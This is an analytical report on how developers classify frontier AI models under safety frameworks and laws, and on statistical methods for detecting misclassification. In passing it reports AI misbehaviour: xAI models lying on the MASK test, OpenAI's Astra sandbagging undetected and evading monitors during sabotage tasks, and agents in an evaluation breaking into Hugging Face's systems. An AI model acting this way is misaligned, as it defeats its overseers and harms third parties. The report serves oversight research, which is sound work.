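The New York State Comptroller's office had more access when it audited the city's enforcement of the law in 2025. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department mostly waited for complaints, and it had received only two in two years. Candidates rarely know how much weight an employer gave to an algorithm's score, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance. But confirming the auditors' 17 potential cases would require evidence of how each employer used its tool.

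### How many AI systems the EU's rules might cover

Nobody can count the missing entries in the EU's register of AI systems without knowing how many systems belong there. Liebl and Klein (2023) attempted something close to such a count in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, written for appliedAI, a German institute that helps companies adopt AI. They classified 106 systems under the draft AI Act, all of the kind companies use in departments such as marketing, production and human resources.

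Of the systems in the sample, 18% were judged high-risk and 42% low-risk, while the other 40% could not be classified. The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The uncertain cases mostly concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety, where the draft left key terms unclear.

These figures can't be used to predict what the register will contain, because the sample was not random and legislators added the Article 6(3) exemption afterwards. But Liebl and Klein could not classify two systems in five, even though they had nothing to gain from a low classification. Companies that would benefit from one could resolve many such cases in their own favour without saying anything plainly false.

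A missing declaration should still be more informative in the EU than in New York City, because providers must list even exempt systems in the EU register. A provider whose recruitment tool is not in the register cannot justify the omission by arguing that the tool does only preparatory work. The provider would need a different reason, such as that the tool serves none of the listed uses or went on sale before the duty to register began.

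### The Gemini 3 Deep Think dispute

Safety frameworks raise the same problem when a developer has to decide whether a model update needs a fresh assessment. On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning before it answers. Gallagher reports that it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

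Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) commits the company to conducting a risk assessment when it first releases a new frontier model, and another for any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google decides whether a version meets that description by running its own tests, including tests of reasoning. It does not have to repeat steps of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate".

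The Midas Project, Gallagher's group, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along, which would mean the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

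The timing fits Gallagher's reading but does not prove it, since a company can have two projects ready in the same month. The jump in the score does not prove it either, because a model can do much better on reasoning problems when it uses more computing power for each answer.

Even if Google was right about the underlying model, its first reply did not settle whether the framework required a new assessment. The commitment covers later versions of the same model, so the answer depends on whether the new Deep Think was such a version and whether its improvement was material. Its rise of 53 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2 looks material, though that benchmark does not measure dangerous abilities.

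Google's earlier results strengthen the case for assessing Deep Think separately. Google reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, from the previous generation, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, an early warning that a model may be nearing a capability threshold. Google could not at first rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold itself, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. It did not name the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro as having reached that alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so an improved version might have had little room left below the capability threshold.

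An outsider who finds no published assessment cannot tell whether Google conducted a full one and kept it private, ran a few quick checks, or correctly concluded that its existing assessment was enough. The re-evaluation clause requires Google to assess a materially better version but does not mention publishing the result, so the missing document does not by itself breach the clause. Its absence could matter more under California's SB 53, which requires a transparency report with each new model and so gives developers a reason to describe a release as a mode of an old one. Google's records of which model answered Deep Think users' questions between 12 and 19 February would settle Gallagher's main claim. The test results and their dates would show whether Google had kept its commitment.

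### Estimating how many declarations are missing

An analyst can estimate a shortfall without knowing which firms are responsible for it:

1. Collect candidates from records that exist for some other purpose, such as advertisements, customer lists, company accounts or outside estimates of training compute.
2. Inspect a random sample of the candidates to estimate what share the rule covers, leaving out any with a lawful delay.
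3. Search for declarations from all the candidates.
4. Test the search on firms known to have declared, to see how many it misses.

The estimate is then

missing declarations = candidates × share covered − declarations found ÷ share of declarations the search finds

Suppose 200 vendors sell new recruitment software in the EU, with one product each. Researchers inspect 50 products and conclude that 30 are required to be in the register. That is 60%, which scales to 120 of the 200, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 92 to 145. The researchers find 70 entries in the register, and their search catches nine in ten, so about 78 probably exist. About 42 are therefore missing, with a range of 14 to 67. Because the whole range is above zero, sampling chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. If they had found 85 entries, the range would have run from about −2 to 51, and there might have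 been no shortfall.

That range leaves out the legal uncertainty, which may be larger. If 15 of the 30 products were covered only on a strict reading of the law, the expected total on a generous reading would be 60 entries, fewer than the 78 that probably exist. The analyst should therefore do the calculation under both readings, because only a shortfall that remains under the generous one is good evidence that vendors have broken the rule.

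Even then, some vendors may not have heard of the duty. Ignorance would be a likely explanation if most of the missing vendors were small, as many of the worst trial sponsors were, and new to the market. If most were experienced vendors for whom the high-risk requirements would be unusually expensive, strategic self-classification would be more plausible.

So few companies train frontier models that an authority can check each one individually instead of estimating a total. When New York State's registration duty begins in January 2027, officials could write to every company whose revenue and estimated training compute might put it over the thresholds, much as the FDA wrote to trial sponsors. If officials had the power to require an answer, each company would have to register or state in writing why the law did not cover it. An auditor could then check that statement against the company's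 accounts and training records.

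## What frontier developers have declared about their models

The table lists the main threshold determinations that five companies made between May 2025 and September 2026, in each company's own terms. It omits some determinations because most of the companies released several versions of each model. The "Certainty" column shows whether a company concluded that its model had reached a level or only that it could not rule this out.

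| Date | Developer and model | Danger | Declared level | Certainty | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | CBRN-3 | Provisional, as a precaution | ASL-3 safeguards |
| August 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-5 | Biological and chemical weapons | High | No definitive evidence | Safeguards for High |
| August 2025 | xAI: Grok 4 | Malicious use and loss of control | "Low risk" (xAI has no ladder of levels) | Overall judgement | Filters on biological and chemical weapons requests |
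| September 2025 | Meta: Code World Model | Cyber, chemical and biological attacks | Moderate | Judged to add little to existing risks | Release permitted |
| September to December 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex | Cyberattacks | Below High | Not reached | No High safeguards for cyberattacks |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind: Gemini 3 Pro | Weapons; cyberattacks | Below both capability thresholds | Not reached, though it reached the early-warning level for cyberattacks | No safeguards tied to those thresholds |
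| February 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyberattacks | High | No definitive evidence | Refusal training, monitoring, rerouting of suspicious requests |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview | Cyberattacks | None, as the voluntary policy had no cyber threshold | Not applicable | Anthropic withheld it from general release anyway |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Below the higher threshold | Not reached, on Anthropic's reading | No safeguards tied to that threshold |
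| April to July 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyberattacks | High | Assessed as High | Safeguards for High |
| July and August 2026 | xAI: Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 | Biological and chemical weapons | Below threshold | Not reached | Existing refusal training and filters |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI: Astra | Cyberattacks | Critical | Not ruled out | Stricter security, pause in some internal work |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI: Astra | Cyberattacks | Critical | Reached | Delayed release, restricted access to advanced cyber functions |

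A company's first declaration at a level takes far more work than later ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex system card*, when the company treated that model as High for biological and chemical risk, it reused the safeguards it had built for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent. Repeating the label therefore took little extra work. This makes the number of new levels a better measure of declarations against a company's interest than the number of models. The table contains four new levels: CBRN-3 at Anthropic, and High in biology, High in cyber and Critical in cyber at OpenAI.

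### GPT-5.3-Codex and its disputed safeguards

In September 2025, OpenAI declared GPT-5-Codex to be below its High level for cyberattacks. In November, it declared the same of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but expected its models to reach High "in the near future". *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* also placed the next model below High. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition.

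An outside test suggests that OpenAI could have declared a lower level. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86% on short network-security tasks, 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% on evading detection, but completed none of the longer attack scenarios. Irregular, a security firm, judged the model "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex and called the High label conservative. OpenAI therefore raised its declared level even though Irregular found little change in capability. A company trying to delay a burdensome label would have kept the level the same while capabilities rose. OpenAI may also have seen improvements that Irregular's tests missed.

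The argument is about the safeguards the label triggered. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and using automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which it calls a less cyber-capable model. If Irregular's comparison is right, rerouting removes little of the danger.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. Gallagher reports that OpenAI acknowledged, on page 29 of its safety report, that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. Commentators Zvi Mowshowitz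 and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Under OpenAI's reading, the company may never have to apply a safeguard that depends on an ability it cannot measure. That does not make the reading insincere, since people often discover a gap in a rule only when they first have to use it. If dated drafts or internal guidance showed that OpenAI staff wrote down the autonomy condition before they had a model that met the rest of the definition, honest disagreement would be the better explanation.

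The dispute also affects how much credit OpenAI should get for declaring High. Declaring a high level commits a company to less if it can decide afterwards which safeguards come with that level. A researcher who recorded only declared levels would count GPT-5.3-Codex as a cautious classification and miss that the safeguards attached to it were disputed and less burdensome.

OpenAI gave this point more attention in later models, though that doesn't settle what the framework required in February. It included a section on misalignment and internal use among the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with High protections. For Astra, it accepted that its safeguards had to cover the model's own unauthorised actions as well as malicious users.

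### xAI's limit on lying

From August 2025, xAI accepted a model for release only if it lied on fewer than half of the 1,000 questions in the MASK test. Testers ask the model a question in a setting that gives it a reason to lie, then separately find out what it believes. An answer counts as a lie if the model's beliefs are consistent and the answer contradicts them.

| Date | Model | Share of lies | Version of the test | Below 0.50? |
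|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | 0.43 | Original | Yes |
| August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 0.72 | Original | No |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 0.47 | Original | Yes |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 0.63 | Original | No |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | 0.49 | Original | Yes |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 0.46 | Original | Yes |
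| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 0.27 | Modified | Yes |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.007 | Regraded | Limit dropped |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 0.019 | Regraded | Limit dropped |

The framework and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) are both dated 20 August 2025, so xAI already knew that its main model passed when it published the limit.

The score closest to the limit is the 0.49 in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it is the rate of lying.) With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is

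1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.031

so the model's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.52. A model that would lie 52% of the time over a very large set of such questions would score below 0.50 on about one set of 1,000 in ten. One that would lie 48% of the time would fail about as often. To measure the rate to within one percentage point, xAI would need about 9,600 questions.

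This margin treats the 1,000 questions as a sample of those a tester might have asked. If only these questions matter, the score would vary less across repeated runs. Grok 4.1 Thinking did comply with the limit as xAI wrote it, but its score is poor evidence that it is more honest than a model scoring 0.51.

The 0.49 score is equally poor evidence of gaming. A developer that ran the test once could get 0.49, as could one that kept retraining until the score dipped below 0.50. xAI trained Grok 4.1 to be more honest and reported that this reduced its lying. That was a genuine adjustment if the training made the model more honest in general, but if it only improved the model's answers to this kind of question, it lowered the score without lowering the risk.

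### Models released over the limit

Two of xAI's releases are more informative than the near miss, because their scores were far too high for chance to explain. Six days after the date on the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a lying rate of 71.9%. xAI said the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

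Gallagher summarises this as a claim that the limit did not apply, but xAI did not mention the limit in the card. The framework made no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledged in the card that customers could use this one as a general-purpose chat model. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater risk when a model acts for its user than when it only chats. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* makes a similar criticism.

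The September release has attracted less notice. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the model passed at 0.47 when it reasoned before answering but failed at 0.63 when it did not. xAI released both modes. Adding an instruction to be truthful reduced the rates to 0.21 and 0.54, which still left the non-reasoning mode over the limit. The card is inconsistent about whether customers got this protection. In one passage, xAI says it uses an honesty instruction in Grok 4 Fast, but in another it says the deployed instructions did not include one.

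These results suggest an ineffective limit rather than concealment. xAI published both failures, although it could have left out the test or reported only the reasoning mode. An analyst looking for suspicious scores just below the 0.50 limit would have focused on Grok 4.1 and overlooked the models that clearly exceeded the limit.

It is also doubtful how much even exact compliance with the limit would have protected anyone. The same critic argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and noted that xAI had not replied.

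### When the test changes

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes "a modified version" of MASK, without explaining the modification, and reports a score of 0.27. Beside it stands 0.43 for Grok 4, the same figure that xAI had published for the original test. Unless Grok 4 happened to score the same on both versions, part of the apparent improvement may come from the change in the test.

By July the score had fallen below 1%. But xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) uses a regraded version of the test that no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is reasonable, because a model that plays a dishonest salesman at a user's request is not trying to deceive the user, but it also favors the company, since it can only lower the score.

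xAI could show how much of the fall was due to the grading by scoring an old model under the new rules and a new model under the old ones. Suppose Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 0.49 originally, would score 0.02 after regrading. Nearly all of the fall would then be due to the rules. If it still scored 0.40, newer models would have become much more honest.

xAI dropped the limit in June 2026, and in July it described the score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The removal is not clear evidence of gaming, because Grok 4.5 scored 0.7% and would have easily passed a limit of 50%, so xAI did not need to remove the limit to release that model. The test may have stopped being useful, or xAI may no longer have wanted to be bound by a numerical limit after twice releasing models that exceeded one.

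xAI's newer declarations are harder to check. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) puts the model below the framework's safety thresholds for biological and chemical knowledge, but the June framework contains no numerical thresholds. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4.6 scored 67%. A year earlier, Grok 4 had scored 60% on the questions that needed no images, against 22% for human experts, and xAI had called biology its "area of highest concern". The company may have good reasons to be less worried now, since high marks on a test do not make someone able to build a weapon. Outsiders cannot tell where the line is, or whether it has moved.

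Cyber scores would be a fragile basis for comparing companies. On CyberGym, a test of building attacks on known software flaws, the July card gave Grok 4.5 80.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 73.7%. Within five weeks the order had reversed, with the August card giving Grok 4.5 79.0% and GPT-5.5 81.8%. OpenAI had declared GPT-5.5 to be High, while xAI has no such level. An analyst using the July figures might have accused xAI of leaving a more dangerous model unlabelled, but the August figures would not have supported that accusation.

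### Rewritten thresholds

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in February 2026. Its May 2025 policy had two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the upper level if it could speed up AI development enough to produce two average years of progress, by the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year. The 2026 policy uses only the measure of two years' progress in one.

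Suppose a model can do everything a junior researcher does, but experienced staff still have to choose the experiments, and the company's progress speeds up by 50%. That model would have crossed a threshold under the 2025 policy but crosses none under the 2026 policy.

The change fits strategic self-classification in some respects. It removed the level that models would reach first, and by Karnofsky's account, staff at the company felt pressure not to declare that models had crossed the upper thresholds. But it also fits an honest revision in other respects. Anthropic announced the new policy and explained its reasons, including that capability levels had proved ambiguous. The new measure also concerns the outcome that people fear, a sudden acceleration, rather than a job description that two managers might interpret differently.

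Anthropic could make the change easier to judge by reporting against both definitions for a year or two. Statistical offices do this when they revise a price index, so that users can tell changes in prices from changes in method. If no model met either definition, the revision would have made no difference to the declarations, but if a model met only the old one, readers would know that the new wording had changed how it was classified.

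Meta has lowered its threshold for catastrophic risk. Under its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, a model met the threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Under *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, it meets the threshold if it would "substantially contribute" to one, which it can do even when a competitor's product offers the same help. But Version 1.1 also committed Meta to stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk, while the corresponding sentence in version 2 refers only to a table of measures, which may or may not include stopping. The new framework could therefore leave Meta no more constrained than before, even though its threshold is easier to meet.

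*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that, without change logs and reasons for each change, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakened commitments. California now requires developers to publish their reasons, but a published reason may be true and still not be why the developer made the change.

### Declarations against interest

A company that declares a high level when it could defend a lower one seems to act against its own interest. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution before establishing that the model had crossed the threshold. Waiting for better evidence would have been cheaper, and the evidence was still ambiguous nine months later.

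This is good evidence that Anthropic did not always choose the least burdensome reading, but it covers only a threshold that the company could cross and still release the model, because it was able to build the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic did not expect to have the safeguards for the upper thresholds ready in time. A company might be less scrupulous when crossing a threshold would require a pause rather than a set of filters.

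On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the higher level, Critical. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, from evaluations over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

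The firmer declaration followed on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks.
- Because the model might have seen that test's answers in training, OpenAI built another from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
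- In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took control of the computer underneath.
- It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

Outsiders can eventually check part of this, which is true of few threshold determinations. OpenAI was reporting the two unknown flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm whether the flaws were real and new.

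The burden on OpenAI is harder to establish. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. But it had already paused some training for two weeks because agents in one of its evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI would probably have done some of the security work without the Critical label. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement and two days after the second.

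The release also depended on OpenAI judging that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, a judgement in its own favour. On OpenAI's set of attempts to get around the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past the refusals, leaving other protections to stop it. OpenAI's declaration of Critical is not evidence that it judged the safeguards accurately, because it could be candid about the level and still overrate the safeguards.

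### Publicity as a motive

A high declaration can also advertise the product. A developer that says a coming model can break into well-defended systems is telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. OpenAI's chief executive had accused Anthropic in April of exploiting this. In the same document that declared Astra Critical, OpenAI called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

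By August, declaring Astra Critical may also have been the safer choice for OpenAI, even if it cared only about its reputation and legal position. Regulators and journalists were watching the company closely after the Hugging Face break-in. If it had rated Astra as High and the model had then caused serious damage, the rating would have looked reckless or dishonest.

Some of OpenAI's disclosures are hard to explain as marketing. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol was. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it, and it could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. These results make the product look less trustworthy without making it look much more useful, so a company declaring Critical purely for publicity would have had good reason to leave them out. Publicity may still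 have played a part, since a company can welcome the attention that an honest warning brings.

### Honest, cautious and strategic records

Honest, cautious and strategic companies would leave different records over time. An honest company declares the level its evidence best supports. A cautious one declares the higher level when in doubt. A strategic one declares whichever level suits it, usually the lower.

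| Feature | Honest | Cautious | Strategic | What developers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared level compared with outside tests | Similar | Higher | Usually lower | OpenAI declared GPT-5.3-Codex High when an outside tester found little change |
| Choice between two readings of a rule | Sometimes the costlier one | Usually the costlier one | Usually the cheaper one | Cheaper for GPT-5.3-Codex's misalignment safeguards and Claude Opus 4.7 |
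| Score above a published limit | Published, no release | No release even just below the limit | Missing or explained away | xAI published two and released both models |
| Changes to thresholds | In either direction, as evidence improves | Mostly stricter | Looser as models approach the line | Anthropic removed a lower level, Meta broadened its test, xAI dropped its limits |
| Timing of a high declaration | Once the results are clear | Before they are clear | When safeguards are ready or attention is useful | OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical within days of the first results |

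No company's decisions all fit one category, so it would be more accurate to classify individual decisions than to call a company honest or strategic. OpenAI was cautious about GPT-5.3-Codex's level but took the less burdensome view of its safeguards. Anthropic took a precaution with Claude Opus 4 but later chose the interpretation that kept Claude Opus 4.7 below the next threshold. xAI was candid about its scores but did not act on its own limit.

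The pattern across decisions is still troubling, because companies erred on the side of caution mainly where they could meet the resulting requirements and still release the model. Where a stricter reading would have required something they could not yet measure or build, they chose the milder one. A strategic company would behave this way, since it gains a reputation for caution while giving up little. But an honest company could leave the same record, because the thresholds with the most demanding requirements describe the most extreme abilities, which models are least likely to have and which are hardest to test for.

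The timing of a declaration could separate these explanations better than the declared level can. A company that delays a declaration until its safeguards are ready will have internal results that pointed to the level weeks or months before the announcement. OpenAI says the gap for Astra was a few days and that it had to pause work because its controls were not ready, which counts against that kind of delay. For biological risk, OpenAI described in June 2025 how it was strengthening its safeguards as its models approached High, and it treated GPT-5 as High that August. That sequence fits either sensible preparation or a company that waited to apply the label until its safeguards were ready. The dates of the first test results that pointed to High would show which of the two happened.

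## How much a dozen developers can tell us

Kleven and Waseem had about a million Pakistani tax returns a year to study. Far fewer companies declare capability levels for AI models. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twenty companies had promised by December 2025 to publish safety frameworks, and twelve had published one. With so few companies, chance can easily produce a suspicious pattern or hide real gaming.

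### Ten models near a threshold

Suppose ten models are close to a threshold such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP and, without gaming, each is equally likely to fall on either side. Eight or more would fall below the threshold by chance 5.5% of the time. An analyst who accepts at most a 5% risk of a false alarm therefore needs to see at least nine below it to flag gaming, which would happen by chance only 1.1% of the time.

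Now suppose gaming moves 40% of the models that belong above the threshold to just below it. Each model then has a 70% chance of falling below, and the chance of seeing nine or ten there is

10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.15

This is the test's power, the probability of detecting gaming when it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which would take about 37 models, with at least 24 of them below the threshold. With ten models, the test reaches 80% power only if gaming moves about five in six of the models that belong above the threshold to below it. Failing to detect gaming is also very weak evidence of honesty, because a count of eight or fewer would occur 99% of the time without gaming and 85% of the time with it.

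Even the starting assumption of equal chances would often be wrong for capability levels. Under the EU code of practice, a developer's risk tiers must include at least one that its model has not reached. If every company's models are below its top tier, that may only show that the companies followed the code.

The calculation also treats the ten models as independent. Models from one company are not, because the same staff apply the same reading of the same framework to each. A standard correction is

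effective number = number of models ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of models per company and ρ (rho) is the correlation between declarations from the same company. If twelve companies each release three models and ρ is 0.5, the 36 models are worth only 18 independent ones. Further releases would add less and less, and the effective number could never exceed 12 ÷ 0.5, or 24. Nobody has measured ρ for AI developers, but if it is that high, twelve companies could not supply the equivalent of 37 independent models however many they released.

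### Gaming that leaves little or no trace

Statistical power also depends on how firms game their classifications. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2022) models researchers who try several analyses to get a smaller p-value. Some stop at the first result below 0.05, which leaves a jump at 0.05 that tests can find. Others run every analysis and report the smallest p-value, which shifts the whole distribution of p-values without a jump and is much harder to detect. A developer that always ran a dangerous-capability test several times and reported the lowest score would be doing the equivalent of the second.

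*When is p-hacking detectable?* (Faridani, 2025) proves that some selective reporting cannot be detected from the reported results. If researchers always get two results and report the larger, and the true effects vary smoothly enough between studies, the published results look exactly like honest results from a field with larger effects. By the same logic, the lower of two danger scores could look like an honest score from a safer model.

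Even when gaming leaves a trace, small amounts are unusually hard to detect. In many statistical problems, the smallest detectable share of cheating shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of results. Faridani shows that if the true effects are spread over a range, no valid test of reported results can detect cheating that shrinks at this rate more often than it raises false alarms, because a slight change in the true effects could explain the data equally well. Faridani's own test did find distortions in economics articles, but it used 19,155 results.

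### How often a flag would be wrong

Suppose one developer in five misclassifies its models, and a statistical test flags 60% of those developers but also 10% of the honest ones. Out of 100 developers, 20 would be misclassifying, and the test would flag 12 of them. It would also flag 8 of the 80 honest developers, so only 12 of the 20 flagged developers would have misclassified their models. If there were only twelve developers and all were honest, the test would still have a 72% chance of flagging at least one.

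The answer depends heavily on how common misclassification was to begin with. Bayes' rule makes this explicit:

odds of guilt after a flag = odds before × (share of guilty flagged ÷ share of honest flagged)

Here the last term is 0.6 ÷ 0.1, or 6. Odds of 1 to 4 become 6 to 4, which is again a probability of 60%. The table shows the probability of guilt for three starting points.

| Before the test | After a test with no flag | After one flag | After two independent flags |
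|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 24% | 65% |
| 20% | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 31% | 86% | 97% |

Nobody knows the true starting figure for AI developers, so an analyst should state the one used and show the result for others. After a single flag, a trusting reader and a suspicious one would still disagree widely. A second flag brings them closer only if it comes from separate evidence, because two tests of the same system cards could both go wrong for the same reason.

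### Error rates from known cartels

The 60% and 10% in this example are invented. Measuring them would require a group of developers known to have misclassified themselves and another known to be honest. Researchers who study cartels have data of this kind. When firms rig bids for public contracts, they agree on who will win, and the others submit deliberately high bids. Once an investigation has exposed a cartel, researchers can check whether statistical tests would have caught it.

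*Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) applies two tests to pairs of firms among 17 road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino, who rigged virtually every contract from January 1999 to March 2005. The first test checks whether two firms' bids still move together after allowing for costs, such as the distance to the site and each firm's existing work. The second checks whether both firms' bids respond to costs in the same way.

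| Reason for the flag | Pairs flagged during the cartel | Pairs flagged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bids move together | 17 of 103 (17%) | 4 of 47 (9%) |
| Bids respond differently to costs | 34 of 103 (33%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |

The second test flagged pairs more often after the cartel had ended than while it was running, but the later figures come from only 40 contracts, and Imhof and colleagues advise caution about them. If the difference is real, a flag should have made an investigator less suspicious. The evidence that the tests missed collusion is stronger. Only 4% of the colluding pairs failed both tests, and 42% passed both.

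The cartel was hard to detect because its written rules favoured firms that were close to the site or had little other work, and those firms would often have won in honest competition too. Yet the cartel raised prices by an estimated 45% or more. An AI developer could hide gaming in a similar way by understating only its borderline models, so that its more capable models still received the higher levels.

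Other cartel tests have done better. Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, trained an algorithm on Swiss contracts already known to be rigged or competitive. Rigged bids tend to be closer together than competitive ones. In Ticino, the standard deviation of bids averaged about 3% of the mean bid during the cartel and almost 10% afterwards. When every bidder belonged to a cartel, the algorithm correctly classified 83% of rigged contracts and 83% of competitive ones. Fixed cut-offs taken from earlier cases identified only 33% of the rigged contracts.

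Even the better method would produce many false accusations. If one contract in five were rigged, more than four in ten of its flags would be wrong. Its accuracy also fell when honest outsiders bid against a cartel, to 67% when outsiders made up about three in ten bidders.

Statistical screening has nevertheless led to a real case. In 2013, the Swiss competition authority opened an investigation into six firms in the See-Gaster region, mainly because of an analysis of their bids. It later added two firms that the analysis had missed. One had not bid for the contracts in the data, and the other was too small to stand out. The authority imposed penalties in 2016. The cartel had only eight members, but they had discussed more than 400 contracts, so each firm left a long record.

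A trained algorithm may also work in markets outside its training data. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025) reports that its best model averaged 91.4% accuracy when trained in one market and tested in another, using markets in Switzerland and the Japanese region of Okinawa. This kind of transfer requires collusion to affect bids in the same direction in every market. There is no reason to expect false capability declarations to resemble rigged road contracts, so an algorithm for detecting them would need to be trained on confirmed cases from AI developers.

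### Following the same firms over time

The closest precedent for a dozen companies that declare repeatedly is Libor, a benchmark interest rate that trillions of dollars of contracts relied on. Every working day, sixteen banks each declared what they would have to pay to borrow dollars. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest figures and averaged the rest. A bank that wanted a lower rate gained nothing by going below the fourth-lowest figure, because its figure would then drop out of the average, so manipulated figures should gather there.

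Youle (2014), in *Essays on Libor Manipulation*, tested this idea on simulated banks. The test detected a manipulating bank in 97% to 100% of samples when manipulation was frequent and strong, but in only 50% to 60% of samples of 150 or 250 days when it was rarer and weaker. Honest banks could also look suspicious, because a manipulator sometimes moved its figure to match theirs. Youle found strong evidence of the predicted pattern in the real figures from 2005 to 2011. This fits the admissions by Barclays and other banks to regulators.

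A bank made 150 declarations in about seven months, while a developer that released five models a year would take thirty years to make as many. The developer could build a longer record by also declaring a level for each kind of danger and each major update, though these declarations would be less independent than those about separate models. Comparing a developer with its own past, as Plosser and Santos did with banks, also rules out lasting differences between companies, such as a stricter framework, as an explanation for the result.

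### New laws and several thresholds

A small sample can reveal a new rule's effect if that effect is very large. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, when researchers had registered that outcome in advance. If only chance were at work, a difference this large would occur about once in 2,000 times.

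Twelve of those 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Their researchers might have reported a success if they had been free to choose the outcome afterwards. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the possibility that new heart drugs also became less effective around 2000. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found that registered studies did not report fewer positive results than unregistered ones, although they had larger samples.

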